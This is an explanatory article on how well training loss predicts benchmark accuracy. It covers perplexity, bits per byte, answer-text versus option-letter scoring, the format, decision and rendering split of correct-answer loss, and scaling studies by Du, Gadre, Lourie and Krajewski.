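# Is training loss a reliable proxy for benchmark accuracy across language-model training objectives?

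## What training loss and benchmark accuracy measure

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, to reduce the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text. Users mostly care about other things, such as whether the model answers questions correctly. Developers measure these with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers.

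Teams routinely use loss to choose between two settings for a large training run, such as two model shapes or two ways of splitting the text, when they cannot pay for the large run twice. They train a small model with each setting and keep the setting that reaches the lower loss. This is a good way to choose only if lower loss comes with better benchmark results for the kind of setting being compared.

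In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 3,700 models from scratch, using nearly a million GPU hours, to find which learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) and batch size (how much text goes into each update) give the lowest loss for a given model size and amount of data. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) applies the same criterion to models below 59 million parameters. According to the site Garry's List, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has an AI agent edit a training script, run it for exactly five minutes and keep the edits that lower the loss on held-out text. Fortune (2026) quotes Karpathy's view that agents can work this way on any metric that is efficient to evaluate, or that has an efficient stand-in such as training a smaller network.

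### Next-token loss and perplexity

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are common words, pieces of words or single bytes from a fixed vocabulary. Most language models are next-token models, also called autoregressive models: at each position the model gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary, based on the tokens that came before. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Averaged over a text of $N$ tokens, this is the next-token cross-entropy:

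$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. A token that the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 nats to the sum, and one that it gave probability 0.01 adds 4.61 nats.

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss and is easier to picture. Li and colleagues used a tokenizer with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all of them has a loss of 11.09 nats on any text and a perplexity of 65,536. The best setting in one of their grids of runs reached a loss of 2.279 nats, or a perplexity of 9.8, which is about the uncertainty of a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Loss and perplexity always rank models in the same order because perplexity rises whenever loss does.

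### When training loss and validation loss agree

Training loss is an average over training text. Developers usually compute it over the last stretch of training, because the loss on a single batch is noisy. Validation loss is the loss on text held out of training.

If a model goes through its data only once, its training loss nearly equals its loss on unseen text, because the loss on each batch is computed before the model has been updated on it. *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes* (2024) states formally that the batches in a single pass are samples from the process that generates the text, so the loss on them is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss on new text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced the Chinchilla model, relies on this reasoning and uses smoothed training loss for its analysis. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal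 Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reports that smoothed training loss matched validation loss to within roughly the sampling error of the validation loss, which had a standard deviation of 0.001 to 0.002.

Li and colleagues found that training and validation loss agreed less closely, but still well enough to choose a learning rate and batch size. Their lowest training loss was 2.279 and their lowest validation loss was 2.038. That gap is far too big to be sampling error, so the validation text was presumably easier to predict. But both losses were lowest at the same point on the grid, a learning rate of 0.00195 and a batch size of 393,216 tokens, and both rose in much the same pattern away from it.

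The agreement fails when training text repeats. A model trained on the same documents many times begins to memorise them, which lowers its training loss without helping it on new text. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), models trained with more passes over less unique text had lower training loss but higher validation loss than models trained with fewer passes over more unique text. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) reports experiments on 10 to 100 million tokens of web text, in which validation loss reached its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 passes and then rose, while training loss kept falling.

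Regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training text too closely, also makes training loss differ from validation loss. One method, dropout, switches off a random part of the network at each training step but leaves the whole network on during validation, so the training loss can be higher than the validation loss. Some developers also add a penalty on large parameters to the quantity that training minimises, and the resulting figure includes a term that doesn't measure prediction error.

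Training loss and benchmark accuracy can also diverge because of the training objective, the prediction task that defines the loss. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compares next-token prediction with masked diffusion, which trains a model to restore tokens randomly replaced with a mask symbol. The masked-diffusion loss is also a cross-entropy, but it covers only the masked positions and averages over light and heavy masking. A loss of 2.5 therefore does not represent the same predictive performance under both objectives.

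Developers also reweight objectives to improve training. *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) says that diffusion training often uses a reweighted cross-entropy in place of the likelihood bound, a computable upper limit on the model's true loss. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (2026) describes a model trained on a next-token loss plus $\alpha$ times a diffusion loss, with $\alpha$ set by the developers. If the next-token loss is 2.5 and the diffusion loss is 3.5, the same model has a training loss of 3.55 with $\alpha = 0.3$ and 4.25 with $\alpha = 0.5$. To compare two values of $\alpha$, a team therefore has to evaluate both models with the same formula on held-out text.

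### Bits per byte

Validation loss per token still cannot compare models with different tokenizers. Tokenizers cut the same text into different numbers of tokens, so the average has a different denominator for each model. A longer token also holds more text, and is usually harder to predict. The common remedy is bits per byte (BPB), which divides the total loss on a text, in bits, by the text's length in bytes:

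$$\text{BPB} = \frac{\text{total loss in nats}}{\ln 2 \times \text{bytes}} = \frac{\text{loss per token in nats}}{\ln 2 \times \text{bytes per token}}$$

The number of bytes per token is the tokenizer's compression rate. The following example uses invented but realistic figures for two models.

| | Tokenizer A | Tokenizer B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per token (nats) | 2.80 | 3.20 |
| Perplexity | 16.4 | 24.5 |
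| Bytes per token | 4 | 5 |
| Bits per byte | 1.01 | 0.92 |

The model with tokenizer A has the lower loss per token and the lower perplexity, but the model with tokenizer B assigns a higher probability to the same one-million-byte text. Tokenizer A splits the text into 250,000 tokens with an average loss of 2.80 nats, for a total of 700,000 nats. Tokenizer B splits it into 200,000 tokens with an average loss of 3.20 nats, for a total of 640,000 nats.

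Converting per-token loss to bits per byte (BPB) requires the compression rate on the same text that supplied the loss. A fair comparison also requires giving each model the same amount of context. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains that evaluation programs often cut long documents into windows as long as the model's input limit. The first tokens of each window are hard to predict because they have little text before them, so a model with longer windows has fewer such tokens and a lower loss for that reason alone. Many researchers call BPB independent of the tokenizer, but *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) disputes this, arguing that even untrained models get different BPB with different tokenizers.

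### How a multiple-choice benchmark produces a score

Zero-shot accuracy is the share of benchmark questions that a model answers correctly with no worked examples in the prompt and no further training. For multiple-choice questions, the evaluation program usually counts the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, rather than having the model write one.

In answer-text scoring, also called cloze scoring, the prompt holds only the question. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for such tests, give the example of a question about what Earth's core mostly consists of, with the options basalt, iron, magma and quartz. The program appends each option to the question in turn and adds up the log-probabilities of the option's tokens:

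$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_{j} \ln p(a_j \mid \text{question}, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1})$$

The correct-answer loss is the negative of the right option's score. It has the same form as the next-token loss but covers only a few tokens of one particular text. Accuracy depends only on whether the right option's score is higher than the other three options' scores, so the correct-answer loss can change a good deal, for reasons unrelated to the choice among options, without changing accuracy.

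In option-letter scoring, the prompt labels the options A to D, and the program compares the probabilities the model assigns to those letters. The model has to connect each option's content with its label, which takes some familiarity with the format. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) notes that the order of the options can affect option-letter scoring but not answer-text scoring, where the model receives each option separately. A hybrid format lists all the options in the prompt and then scores the full text of each.

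Answer-text scoring is biased towards short options, because every extra token lowers the summed log-probability. Schaeffer and Koyejo use a question about which piece of safety equipment keeps mold spores out of the respiratory system. Suppose a model gives the right option, "breathing mask", a total of −9.0 nats and the wrong option, "lead apron", a total of −8.0, so the apron scores higher on the raw sum. Counting the space in front, the options have 15 and 11 characters, which gives −0.60 and −0.73 per character, so the mask scores higher after normalisation. The evaluation library that Biderman and colleagues maintain reports accuracy both ways, as "acc" for the raw sums and "acc_norm" for the length-normalised ones. (They describe the divisor as bytes, Schaeffer and Koyejo as characters; the two counts are almost always equal in plain English text.) Dividing by the number of tokens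 is also possible, but the score would then depend on the tokenizer. Another correction subtracts the log-probability that the option has without the question, so that an option is not penalised merely for unusual wording. Gu and colleagues recommend this for three of their ten benchmarks, division by characters for five, and no correction for two. Length bias is hardly a problem when the model is scored on option letters instead of answer text.

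Chance level is the accuracy expected from random guessing, which is 25% with four options and 50% with two. An accuracy of 60% is therefore fair on a four-option benchmark but poor on a two-option one. A common rescaling, (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance), converts that 60% to 47% with four options and 20% with two. A model that has learned nothing can also score slightly above or below chance level. Schaeffer and Koyejo calculate that a model with equal probabilities for all tokens scores 22.95% on the answer letters of MMLU, a large set of exam questions, because ties go to the first option, which is correct for 22.95% of the questions.

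The answer format matters most for the small models that teams use to try out settings. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Biderman and colleagues measured Falcon-7B's zero-shot accuracy as 40.2% when scored by answer text and 25.9%, about chance, when scored by letter. For Mistral-7B, a stronger model of similar size, the figures were 50.1% and 72.4%. Gu and colleagues found that one model's letter accuracy on MMLU stayed at chance until about 400 billion training tokens, while its answer-text accuracy was already above chance. A team that scores small trial runs by letter may see no difference between two settings, even if their losses are far apart.

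Scoring choices can largely reverse a ranking of models. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) ranked six Norwegian models that differ only in their training text under two evaluation setups. One setup used answer text and accuracy. The other used answer letters and the probability of the right answer, and combined the tasks differently. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of −0.6, where −1 means exactly opposite orders. Both setups put five worked examples in the prompt, so the figures are not zero-shot, but the problem applies to zero-shot evaluation too. Any claim that loss predicts accuracy is therefore about accuracy under a particular scoring method.

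Accuracy is also noisy. Each question is scored 0 or 1, and ARC-Challenge has only 1,172 test questions. In Biderman and colleagues' results, the 95% intervals are about ±2 to 3 percentage points on ARC-Challenge and ±0.7 to 0.8 on the much larger MMLU. Validation loss averages over many tokens and responds to every small change in the model's probabilities. This precision is the main reason to choose settings by loss, and it would be a strong reason if loss and accuracy reliably agreed on which setting is better.

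### Three claims about loss and accuracy

Here, a model family is a set of models that share an objective, architecture, tokenizer and training data, and differ mainly in size or amount of training. With this term, we can separate three claims that people often conflate when they say that lower loss means a better model.

There is good evidence that accuracy rises as loss falls when a single training recipe is scaled up. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with the same text collection, tokenizer and architecture, and found that models with equal loss scored about the same on 12 tasks, whatever their size. On MMLU, however, accuracy stayed near 25% until the loss fell to about 2.2. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extends the result to several strategies for stretching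 a limited dataset, with all runs falling on a single curve of benchmark score against validation BPB.

A team choosing between two candidate settings needs to know whether the one with the lower loss also has the higher accuracy when model size and the amount of data are fixed. The differences in loss are much smaller here than across model sizes. When Li and colleagues compared published formulas for the learning rate and batch size on one model, the worst formula led to a loss about 0.95% above the best they found, and their own to a loss 0.09% above it. At a loss near 2.3 nats, those two formulas differ by about 0.02 nats. If accuracy rises by 20 points for each nat that loss falls as a model is scaled up, a difference of 0.02 nats predicts a gain of 0.4 points. Any direct effect of the setting on accuracy can easily be larger than that, yet it would barely change a near-perfect correlation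 measured over the whole range of model sizes.

Some evidence suggests that settings do have such effects. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varies weight decay, a form of regularisation that shrinks the parameters slightly at each update. Models with lower validation loss tended to get better results, but three of five groups of models included cases where the model with the lower loss did worse. The paper measures accuracy after further training on reasoning problems, so it is only indirect evidence about zero-shot accuracy.

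The broadest claim is that loss can rank models from different families, such as a next-token model and a diffusion model, or models with different tokenizers. Loss may mean different things for such models, whereas its meaning stays fixed when a single recipe is scaled up, so the smooth curves of Du and colleagues are not evidence for or against this claim. There are fewer direct comparisons, and their results are mixed. In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), next-token and diffusion variants ranked in broadly the same order by average zero-shot accuracy on eight benchmarks as by likelihood, the probability each gives to text. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared models with different tokenizers and found only weak correlations between bits per byte (BPB) and benchmark scores.

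## Why loss can fall while accuracy does not rise

Several steps of arithmetic separate a model's loss on general text from its accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark. The steps go from the average loss to the loss on the correct answer, then to the correct option's share of the probability the model gives to all the options, and finally to a score of 0 or 1 for each question. Each step discards information, so a model's loss can fall without its answers changing. The correct option's share also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, which the correct-answer loss leaves out.

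### From general text to the correct answer

The average loss gives every token the same weight, but few tokens in general text depend on what a benchmark tests. If one token in a thousand depends on school science, and a model's loss on those tokens falls by one nat, the average falls by only 0.001 nats, about the sampling error of a good validation set. Slightly better prediction of punctuation or stock phrases could lower the average by more without improving accuracy on science questions.

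Frequent facts also dominate the average loss. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) analyses this for training in 4-bit arithmetic, which needs less compute but is less precise. Suppose the low precision doubles the number of times a fact must appear in training before the model learns it. If the model has already learned the frequent facts, their loss barely changes, so the average can look almost normal even though every rare fact must appear twice as many times to be learned.

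One possible remedy is to give some tokens more weight than others. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) trains a small layer on top of an existing language model to weight each validation token, then predicts benchmark scores from the weighted loss. On MMLU, the typical error was about 15 percentage points for the plain average (mean squared error 0.0240) and 4 for the weighted loss (0.00145). On HellaSwag, however, where a model chooses the right ending for a short passage, the plain average predicted slightly better. Loss measured on the benchmark's own correct answers did worst on all four benchmarks in the comparison, with a typical error of 18 points on MMLU, so using it does not by itself solve the problem.

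### From the correct answer to a right-or-wrong score

The right option's share is its probability divided by the total for all the options:

$$\text{share} = \frac{p(\text{right option} \mid \text{question})}{\sum_{c} p(\text{option } c \mid \text{question})}$$

The correct option's share is its probability divided by the total probability of all four options. If a model doubles all four probabilities, its loss on the correct option falls by one bit (0.69 nats), but the share stays the same.

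Accuracy then depends only on which option has the largest share, not on how far it leads. With four options and no correction for length, the model always answers correctly if the right option's share is above 1/2, and always wrongly if it is below 1/4. Between those values, the result depends on how the model divides the rest among the wrong options. For example, if the right option has a share of 0.4, the model answers correctly when the wrong options have 0.2 each, but wrongly when one of them has the remaining 0.6.

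*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each step weakens the relationship between a model's score and its training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it. The study used five model families: Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360. Some include many sizes (Pythia has eight, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters), and others include checkpoints, copies of one model saved at different points in training. The researchers tested the models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and treated each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately.

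For each question separately, they calculated the correlation between training compute and score across the models of one family. The scores were the right answer's log-probability, probability and share, as well as accuracy and the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the options' shares and their ideal values, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the others.

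On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of the questions had a rank correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the right answer. Using the probability instead gives the same rank correlations. Dividing that probability by the total probability of the answer options cut the figure to 40%. The Brier score did about as well as this share, and accuracy did worse than either. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns. Across benchmarks, model families and ways of summarising the correlations, the metrics came out in this order at least 82.4% of the time with Pearson correlations, 85.6% with Spearman and 90.4% with Kendall.

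Some of the last drop, from share to accuracy, is unavoidable. A score that can only be 0 or 1 cannot correlate perfectly with compute, even if more compute never turns a right answer into a wrong one. If only the top fifth of a large set of models by compute answer a question correctly, the rank correlation cannot exceed about 0.69. The share is continuous, so this limit does not explain the drop from 90% to 40%, which comes from the wrong options.

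Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of both the right and wrong options tend to rise with compute. This makes sense because a model that learns what kind of phrase answers a question will raise the probability of every plausible phrase of that kind. But for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

### Why averaging helps only in part

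Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations do not cancel out over a whole benchmark. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the model's answer changes only if one of them is close to overtaking the right option or has already overtaken it. The average probability on wrong options is therefore a poor predictor of how many questions a model gets right.

Benchmark averages can still be very regular. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted S-shaped curves to predict benchmark accuracy from log-probability, evaluation loss and Brier score. Most of these measures gave an $R^2$ above 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. Forecasts for larger models had an average relative error of over 6% when made by predicting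 loss from compute and then accuracy from loss, against about 2% when made by predicting accuracy directly from compute. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to errors that accumulate over two fitted curves, so it is not strong evidence against the link between loss and accuracy.

These two results are compatible. As one recipe is scaled up, the probabilities on wrong options can change regularly, so average accuracy follows a smooth curve. Another recipe may distribute those probabilities differently and follow a different curve. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) fits a separate curve from correct-answer BPB to accuracy for each pair of benchmark and training dataset, because the relationship varied significantly with the source and filtering of the data.

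The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Singh, Yu and colleagues (*To Memorize or to Retrieve*, 2026) trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters and tested them with and without retrieval, which adds relevant passages to the prompt. Retrieval helped small, lightly trained models most when measured by correct-answer loss, but large, heavily trained models most when measured by accuracy. For six multiple-choice benchmarks, the researchers fitted how the gain from retrieval depends on model size and amount of training. The Brier-score and accuracy fits agreed on the direction of both effects on five benchmarks, while the correct-answer-loss and accuracy fits agreed on only one. The Brier score includes the probabilities of the wrong options but doesn't round answers to right or wrong, so the reversal appears even without rounding. Retrieval changes the prompt, not the training,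 but a team comparing training methods by correct-answer loss could be misled in the same way.

### The format, decision and rendering terms

Schaeffer and Koyejo, who also worked on the five-family study, give an exact account of what correct-answer loss contains. Let $x$ be the question, $y^*$ the exact text of the right answer and $c^*$ the right option. Let $F$ be the event that the model's response is one of the options, and $Y$ the option it gives. The chain rule of probability splits the loss into three terms:

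$$-\log p(y^* \mid x) = \underbrace{-\log p(F \mid x)}_{\text{format}} \; \underbrace{-\log p(Y = c^* \mid F, x)}_{\text{decision}} \; \underbrace{-\log p(y^* \mid Y = c^*, F, x)}_{\text{rendering}}$$

The format term is the part of the loss that depends on how likely the model is to give one of the options rather than other text. The decision term depends on how likely the model is to pick the right option, given that it picks one of them. This term equals the negative logarithm of the right option's share of the probability on all the options. The rendering term depends on how likely the model is to use the exact wording, given that it picks the right option.

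On a multiple-choice benchmark, each option is usually a single string. In that case the rendering term is zero, and the evaluation program can compute the other two exactly from the options' probabilities. A correct paraphrase counts as a response outside the options. If the right option is "iron" and a model gives "mainly iron" a higher probability, this increases the format term even though "mainly iron" is also correct.

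In this example, two models answer a question with four options. Model A divides the probability it does not give the correct option evenly among the three wrong ones, while Model B strongly favours one of them.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability on all four options | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| Right option's share | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Largest wrong option's share | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Probability of the right option | 1/32 | 1/16 |
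| Format term | 4 bits | 2 bits |
| Decision term | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Correct-answer loss | 5 bits | 4 bits |
| Answer | Right | Wrong |

Model B has the lower loss because it is better at predicting that one of these four phrases will follow. Its loss is 2 bits lower on format and only 1 bit higher on the decision. If a change in training turned model A into model B, the loss on this question would fall, but the answer would become wrong.

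The format term can be large. Schaeffer and Koyejo calculated the split for an untrained model that gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability. With a vocabulary of about 39,000 tokens, the loss on MMLU's right answers averaged about 135 bits, of which 95.5 came from the format term and 40.0 from the decision term. Enlarging the vocabulary to about a million tokens added 27.8 bits, 20.0 of them in the format term, while accuracy stayed at chance. The format term also accounted for most of the differences in correct-answer BPB between trained models with different tokenizers.

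Using the decision term alone would remove the format problem, but it still would not match accuracy exactly. Suppose one model gives the right option a share of 0.4 and a single wrong option 0.6, while another gives the right option 0.3 and each of three wrong options about 0.23. The first model has the lower decision term (1.32 bits against 1.74), but only the second answers correctly.

### Why a loss on exact text must count wording

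The rendering term matters when a model writes its own answer, because many worked solutions lead to the same number and many programs pass the same tests. Any of them counts as correct on a benchmark, but the loss on a reference answer depends on the probability the model assigns to that exact text.

A loss that ignored wording would lose a useful property of log loss, strict propriety. A score is strictly proper if predicting the true distribution, whatever that distribution is, gives a better expected score than any other prediction. This property is one reason why minimising log loss pushes a model towards the true distribution of its training text. Schaeffer and Koyejo's Proposition 1 states that if two or more responses have the same outcome, a score that depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes cannot be strictly proper over exact responses.

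A small case shows why. Take a question whose answer is four, and count "4" and "four" as the same outcome.

| Response | Prediction 1 | Prediction 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "4" | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| "four" | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| "5" | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Both predictions give the right outcome a probability of 0.8, so any score that depends only on outcomes must be the same for both. But if prediction 1 is the true distribution of responses, a strictly proper score must be better on average for prediction 1, so no score can meet both requirements. Under the log loss, the expected loss of prediction 2 is about 0.63 bits higher, and the entire difference comes from wording.

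The proposition does not rule out a strictly proper score over outcomes. On a multiple-choice question, the decision term is such a score, because it is the log loss over the options. The decision term is much harder to compute for written answers because nobody can add up the probabilities of all the correct solutions, so researchers use a reference solution or sample answers from the model. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits the pass rate, which reflects whether a model solves a problem within a set number of attempts, to training compute. According to Schaeffer and Koyejo, the probability of reference solutions tracks pass rates as pretraining scales up.

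### Whether loss and accuracy converge near the true distribution

There is a good argument that these problems should shrink as models improve. Expected log loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the true distribution of the text, and a model with those probabilities would also be the best judge of which continuation is most likely. Near that point, lower loss should come with better choices. Schaeffer and Koyejo conjecture, but have not proved, that this holds only near that point, and that further away a model can lower its loss through format and rendering without getting better at telling right continuations from wrong ones.

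By Pinsker's inequality, if a model's expected loss on the responses to a question is within 0.02 nats of the lowest possible value, its probability for any response is within 0.1 of the true one. The model will therefore pick the right option whenever that option's true probability is more than 0.2 above every wrong option's. This guarantee is little help for answer-text scoring, where all the options together may have only a few percent of the probability. It also assumes that the right option is the most likely continuation. Web text contains common misconceptions, so even a perfect predictor of web text could prefer a wrong answer.

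Testing the conjecture would require knowing how far each model is from the true distribution, which is unknown for natural text because nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Researchers could instead generate text from a process they design, such as an artificial grammar combined with a table of facts, and calculate the lowest possible loss directly. They could then train several groups of models, varying the tokenizer or objective within each group, bring each group to a different distance from that minimum, and correlate loss with accuracy within each group. The conjecture predicts a stronger correlation in the groups closer to the minimum. Differences in loss and accuracy would probably also be smaller there, so each setting would need several runs with different random seeds to separate a real correlation from noise.

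## One objective and one tokenizer at growing scale and on different data

Loss is most likely to predict accuracy when the models being compared share an objective, a tokenizer and an architecture, because it then means the same thing for each. Several groups have trained large collections of such models. Some varied only model size and the amount of training, and others also varied the training text.

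### Models of different sizes with the same loss

Du and colleagues trained next-token models of seven sizes, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on a 4:1 mixture of English and Chinese. They trained three of the models (1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters) on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch on 33 to 500 billion tokens each and compared the finished models. This second experiment avoids relying on checkpoints from the middle of a long run, which are not quite comparable with finished models because developers lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which reduces the loss.

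The 12 tasks covered six task types in two languages, and only four were zero-shot. The correlations below come from the three long runs, with the English task first.

| Task type | English | Chinese | Worked examples in the prompt | Rank correlation of score with loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions | TriviaQA | NLPCC-KBQA | Yes | −0.996, −0.984 |
| Choosing what happens next | HellaSwag | ClozeT | No | −0.996, −0.986 |
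| Questions about a passage | RACE | C3 | Yes | −0.977, −0.988 |
| Finding what a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande | CLUEWSC | No | −0.978, −0.947 |
| Exam questions | MMLU | C-Eval | Yes | −0.804, −0.831 |
| Mathematical word problems | GSM8K | GSM8K-Chinese | Yes | −0.975, −0.948 |

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because loss falls and most scores rise over a single run, so almost any measure of progress would have a rank correlation near −1 with loss. The stronger evidence is that, on each task, the points for all model sizes fell on one curve, so loss predicted scores better than size alone did. Near a loss of 2.00, for example, two of the model sizes had indistinguishable TriviaQA scores.

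Du and colleagues found much the same pattern in values they read off the published plots for Meta's LLaMA models, which have 7 to 65 billion parameters. The exception was the largest model, which did worse than smaller models with the same loss while its loss was above 1.8. That period covers only the first tenth of its training, and smoothing of the published curves may explain the difference.

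Accuracy on MMLU stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and the same threshold appeared on C-Eval and the two sets of word problems. Accuracy can miss gradual progress, so Du and colleagues also measured the probability of the right option and the Brier score on the two exams. The probability began to improve at the same threshold. The Brier score started falling earlier, but it can fall without the model learning anything about the questions. For example, with four options, a model that confidently picks at random averages 1.5, while one that gives each option a probability of 1/4 scores 0.75.

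The answer format may contribute to the threshold, since small models often cannot use option letters on MMLU. But it can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy on RACE, which has a similar format, improved from the start, and the word problems have no answer options. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to this training text and tokenizer. While a model's loss remains above such a threshold, lowering it will not improve MMLU accuracy, even though it brings the model closer to the point where accuracy starts to rise.

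### Average error as a function of validation loss

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, proposed a formula for the relationship. They trained 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all with one tokenizer, on three datasets drawn wholly or mostly from the web: C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. The amount of training ranged from 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They measured the loss $L$ on held-out text from C4, and the error as the share of wrong answers averaged over a set of tasks:

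$$\text{Err}(L) = \varepsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error that very poor models approach, and $k$ and $\gamma$ are constants fitted to the data. A given fall in loss always multiplies the gap between $\varepsilon$ and the model's error by the same factor. If $\gamma$ were 1, for example, a fall of 0.1 nats would increase the gap by about 10.5%. In terms of perplexity, the formula is a power law.

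Gadre and colleagues forecast a large model's error by predicting its loss from its compute and its ratio of tokens to parameters, then putting that loss into the formula. They fitted the formula to six models with at most 1.4 billion parameters and tested it on models with 6.9 billion parameters, each of which took about 20 times as much compute as the six together. The table gives the difference between the predicted and actual error rates as a percentage of the actual rate.

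| Training data | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.94% |

The forecasts were very accurate for the average across tasks but often poor for single tasks. For example, if a model gets 30% of HellaSwag questions wrong, a forecast with a relative error of 80% would be either 54% or 6%.

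The 0.05% miss is probably partly luck. When Gadre and colleagues left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit, the same forecast missed by 10.64%. A forecast for a smaller model trained on 900 billion tokens missed by 3.6%. The models used to fit the error formula also took about 11 times as much compute as those used to fit the loss formula.

Gadre and colleagues chose the 17 tasks from an initial 46, keeping those on which at least one model of 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance. This sensibly avoids adding noise to the average, but it favours tasks that small models can already do to some extent. Some of the 17 use worked examples, so the average is only partly zero-shot.

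### Tasks that do not follow the average

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined all 46 tasks and sorted them by how the score changed with loss. On 18 of them (39%), the score was close to a straight line after an exponential transform of the loss, as the formula above implies. The other 28 fell into five groups. In inverse scaling, the score gets worse as loss falls. In nonmonotonic scaling, it changes direction. Scores on noisy tasks improve overall but with too much scatter for a useful forecast, and trendless tasks show no clear relationship between score and loss. In breakthrough scaling, the score stays flat and then climbs along an S-shaped curve.

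Loss is still useful on some of the 61% of tasks. On a breakthrough task, the model with the lower loss does at least as well, apart from noise, and the only difficulty is extrapolating from the flat part of the curve. The four tasks on which Du and colleagues found a threshold would fall into this group. Most of the models were small, so some trendless tasks may have been too hard for them. Inverse and nonmonotonic tasks are the real counterexamples to loss as a proxy, because a lower loss can go with a lower score on them.

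Averaging scores across tasks reduces noise. If the errors on 16 tasks are independent and about equally large, the error of their average is about a quarter of the error on a single task. Averaging also hides a task that gets worse among many that improve, which is a problem if a team needs that particular ability and not only a good average.

A task's category can also depend on the setup. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's models with 200 checkpoints from DataDecide, a project that uses small training runs to rank datasets. Performance on CommonsenseQA was nonmonotonic for Gadre's models but improved smoothly for DataDecide's. The two projects used different prompts and architectures, and Gadre's version of the benchmark had fewer answer options. Performance on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, looked trendless for the DataDecide models, apparently because their losses covered too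 narrow a range. A team comparing two settings at one model size has a much narrower range of losses.

A more serious problem was that the comparison between training datasets depended on the validation text. Lourie and colleagues plotted benchmark scores against loss on C4, then against loss on a collection of code in 100 programming languages. On HellaSwag, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama shared one curve when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models scored much higher at a given loss when it was measured on code. On CoQA, which asks conversational questions about a passage, the RedPajama models scored higher at a given C4 loss, while the C4 models scored higher at a given code loss.

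A likely reason is that RedPajama contains a lot of code, while C4 is mostly English prose. A C4 model has a high loss on code relative to its ability in English. A C4 model with the same code loss as a RedPajama model is therefore probably larger or trained for longer, which makes it better at English tasks. Averaging over tasks does not remove this bias, because the choice of validation text shifts the C4 models in the same direction on every task.

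### Predicting accuracy from compute alone

For a fixed recipe, loss may not be needed at all. Krajewski and colleagues predict accuracy directly from training compute $C$, using models of up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion training tokens. Their law uses the rescaled accuracy $Q'$, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for a perfect score:

$$-\ln Q' = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

$A$ and $\alpha$ are constants for each benchmark. The estimate of chance level is the average score of ten tiny trained models. The law holds for a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, here 20.

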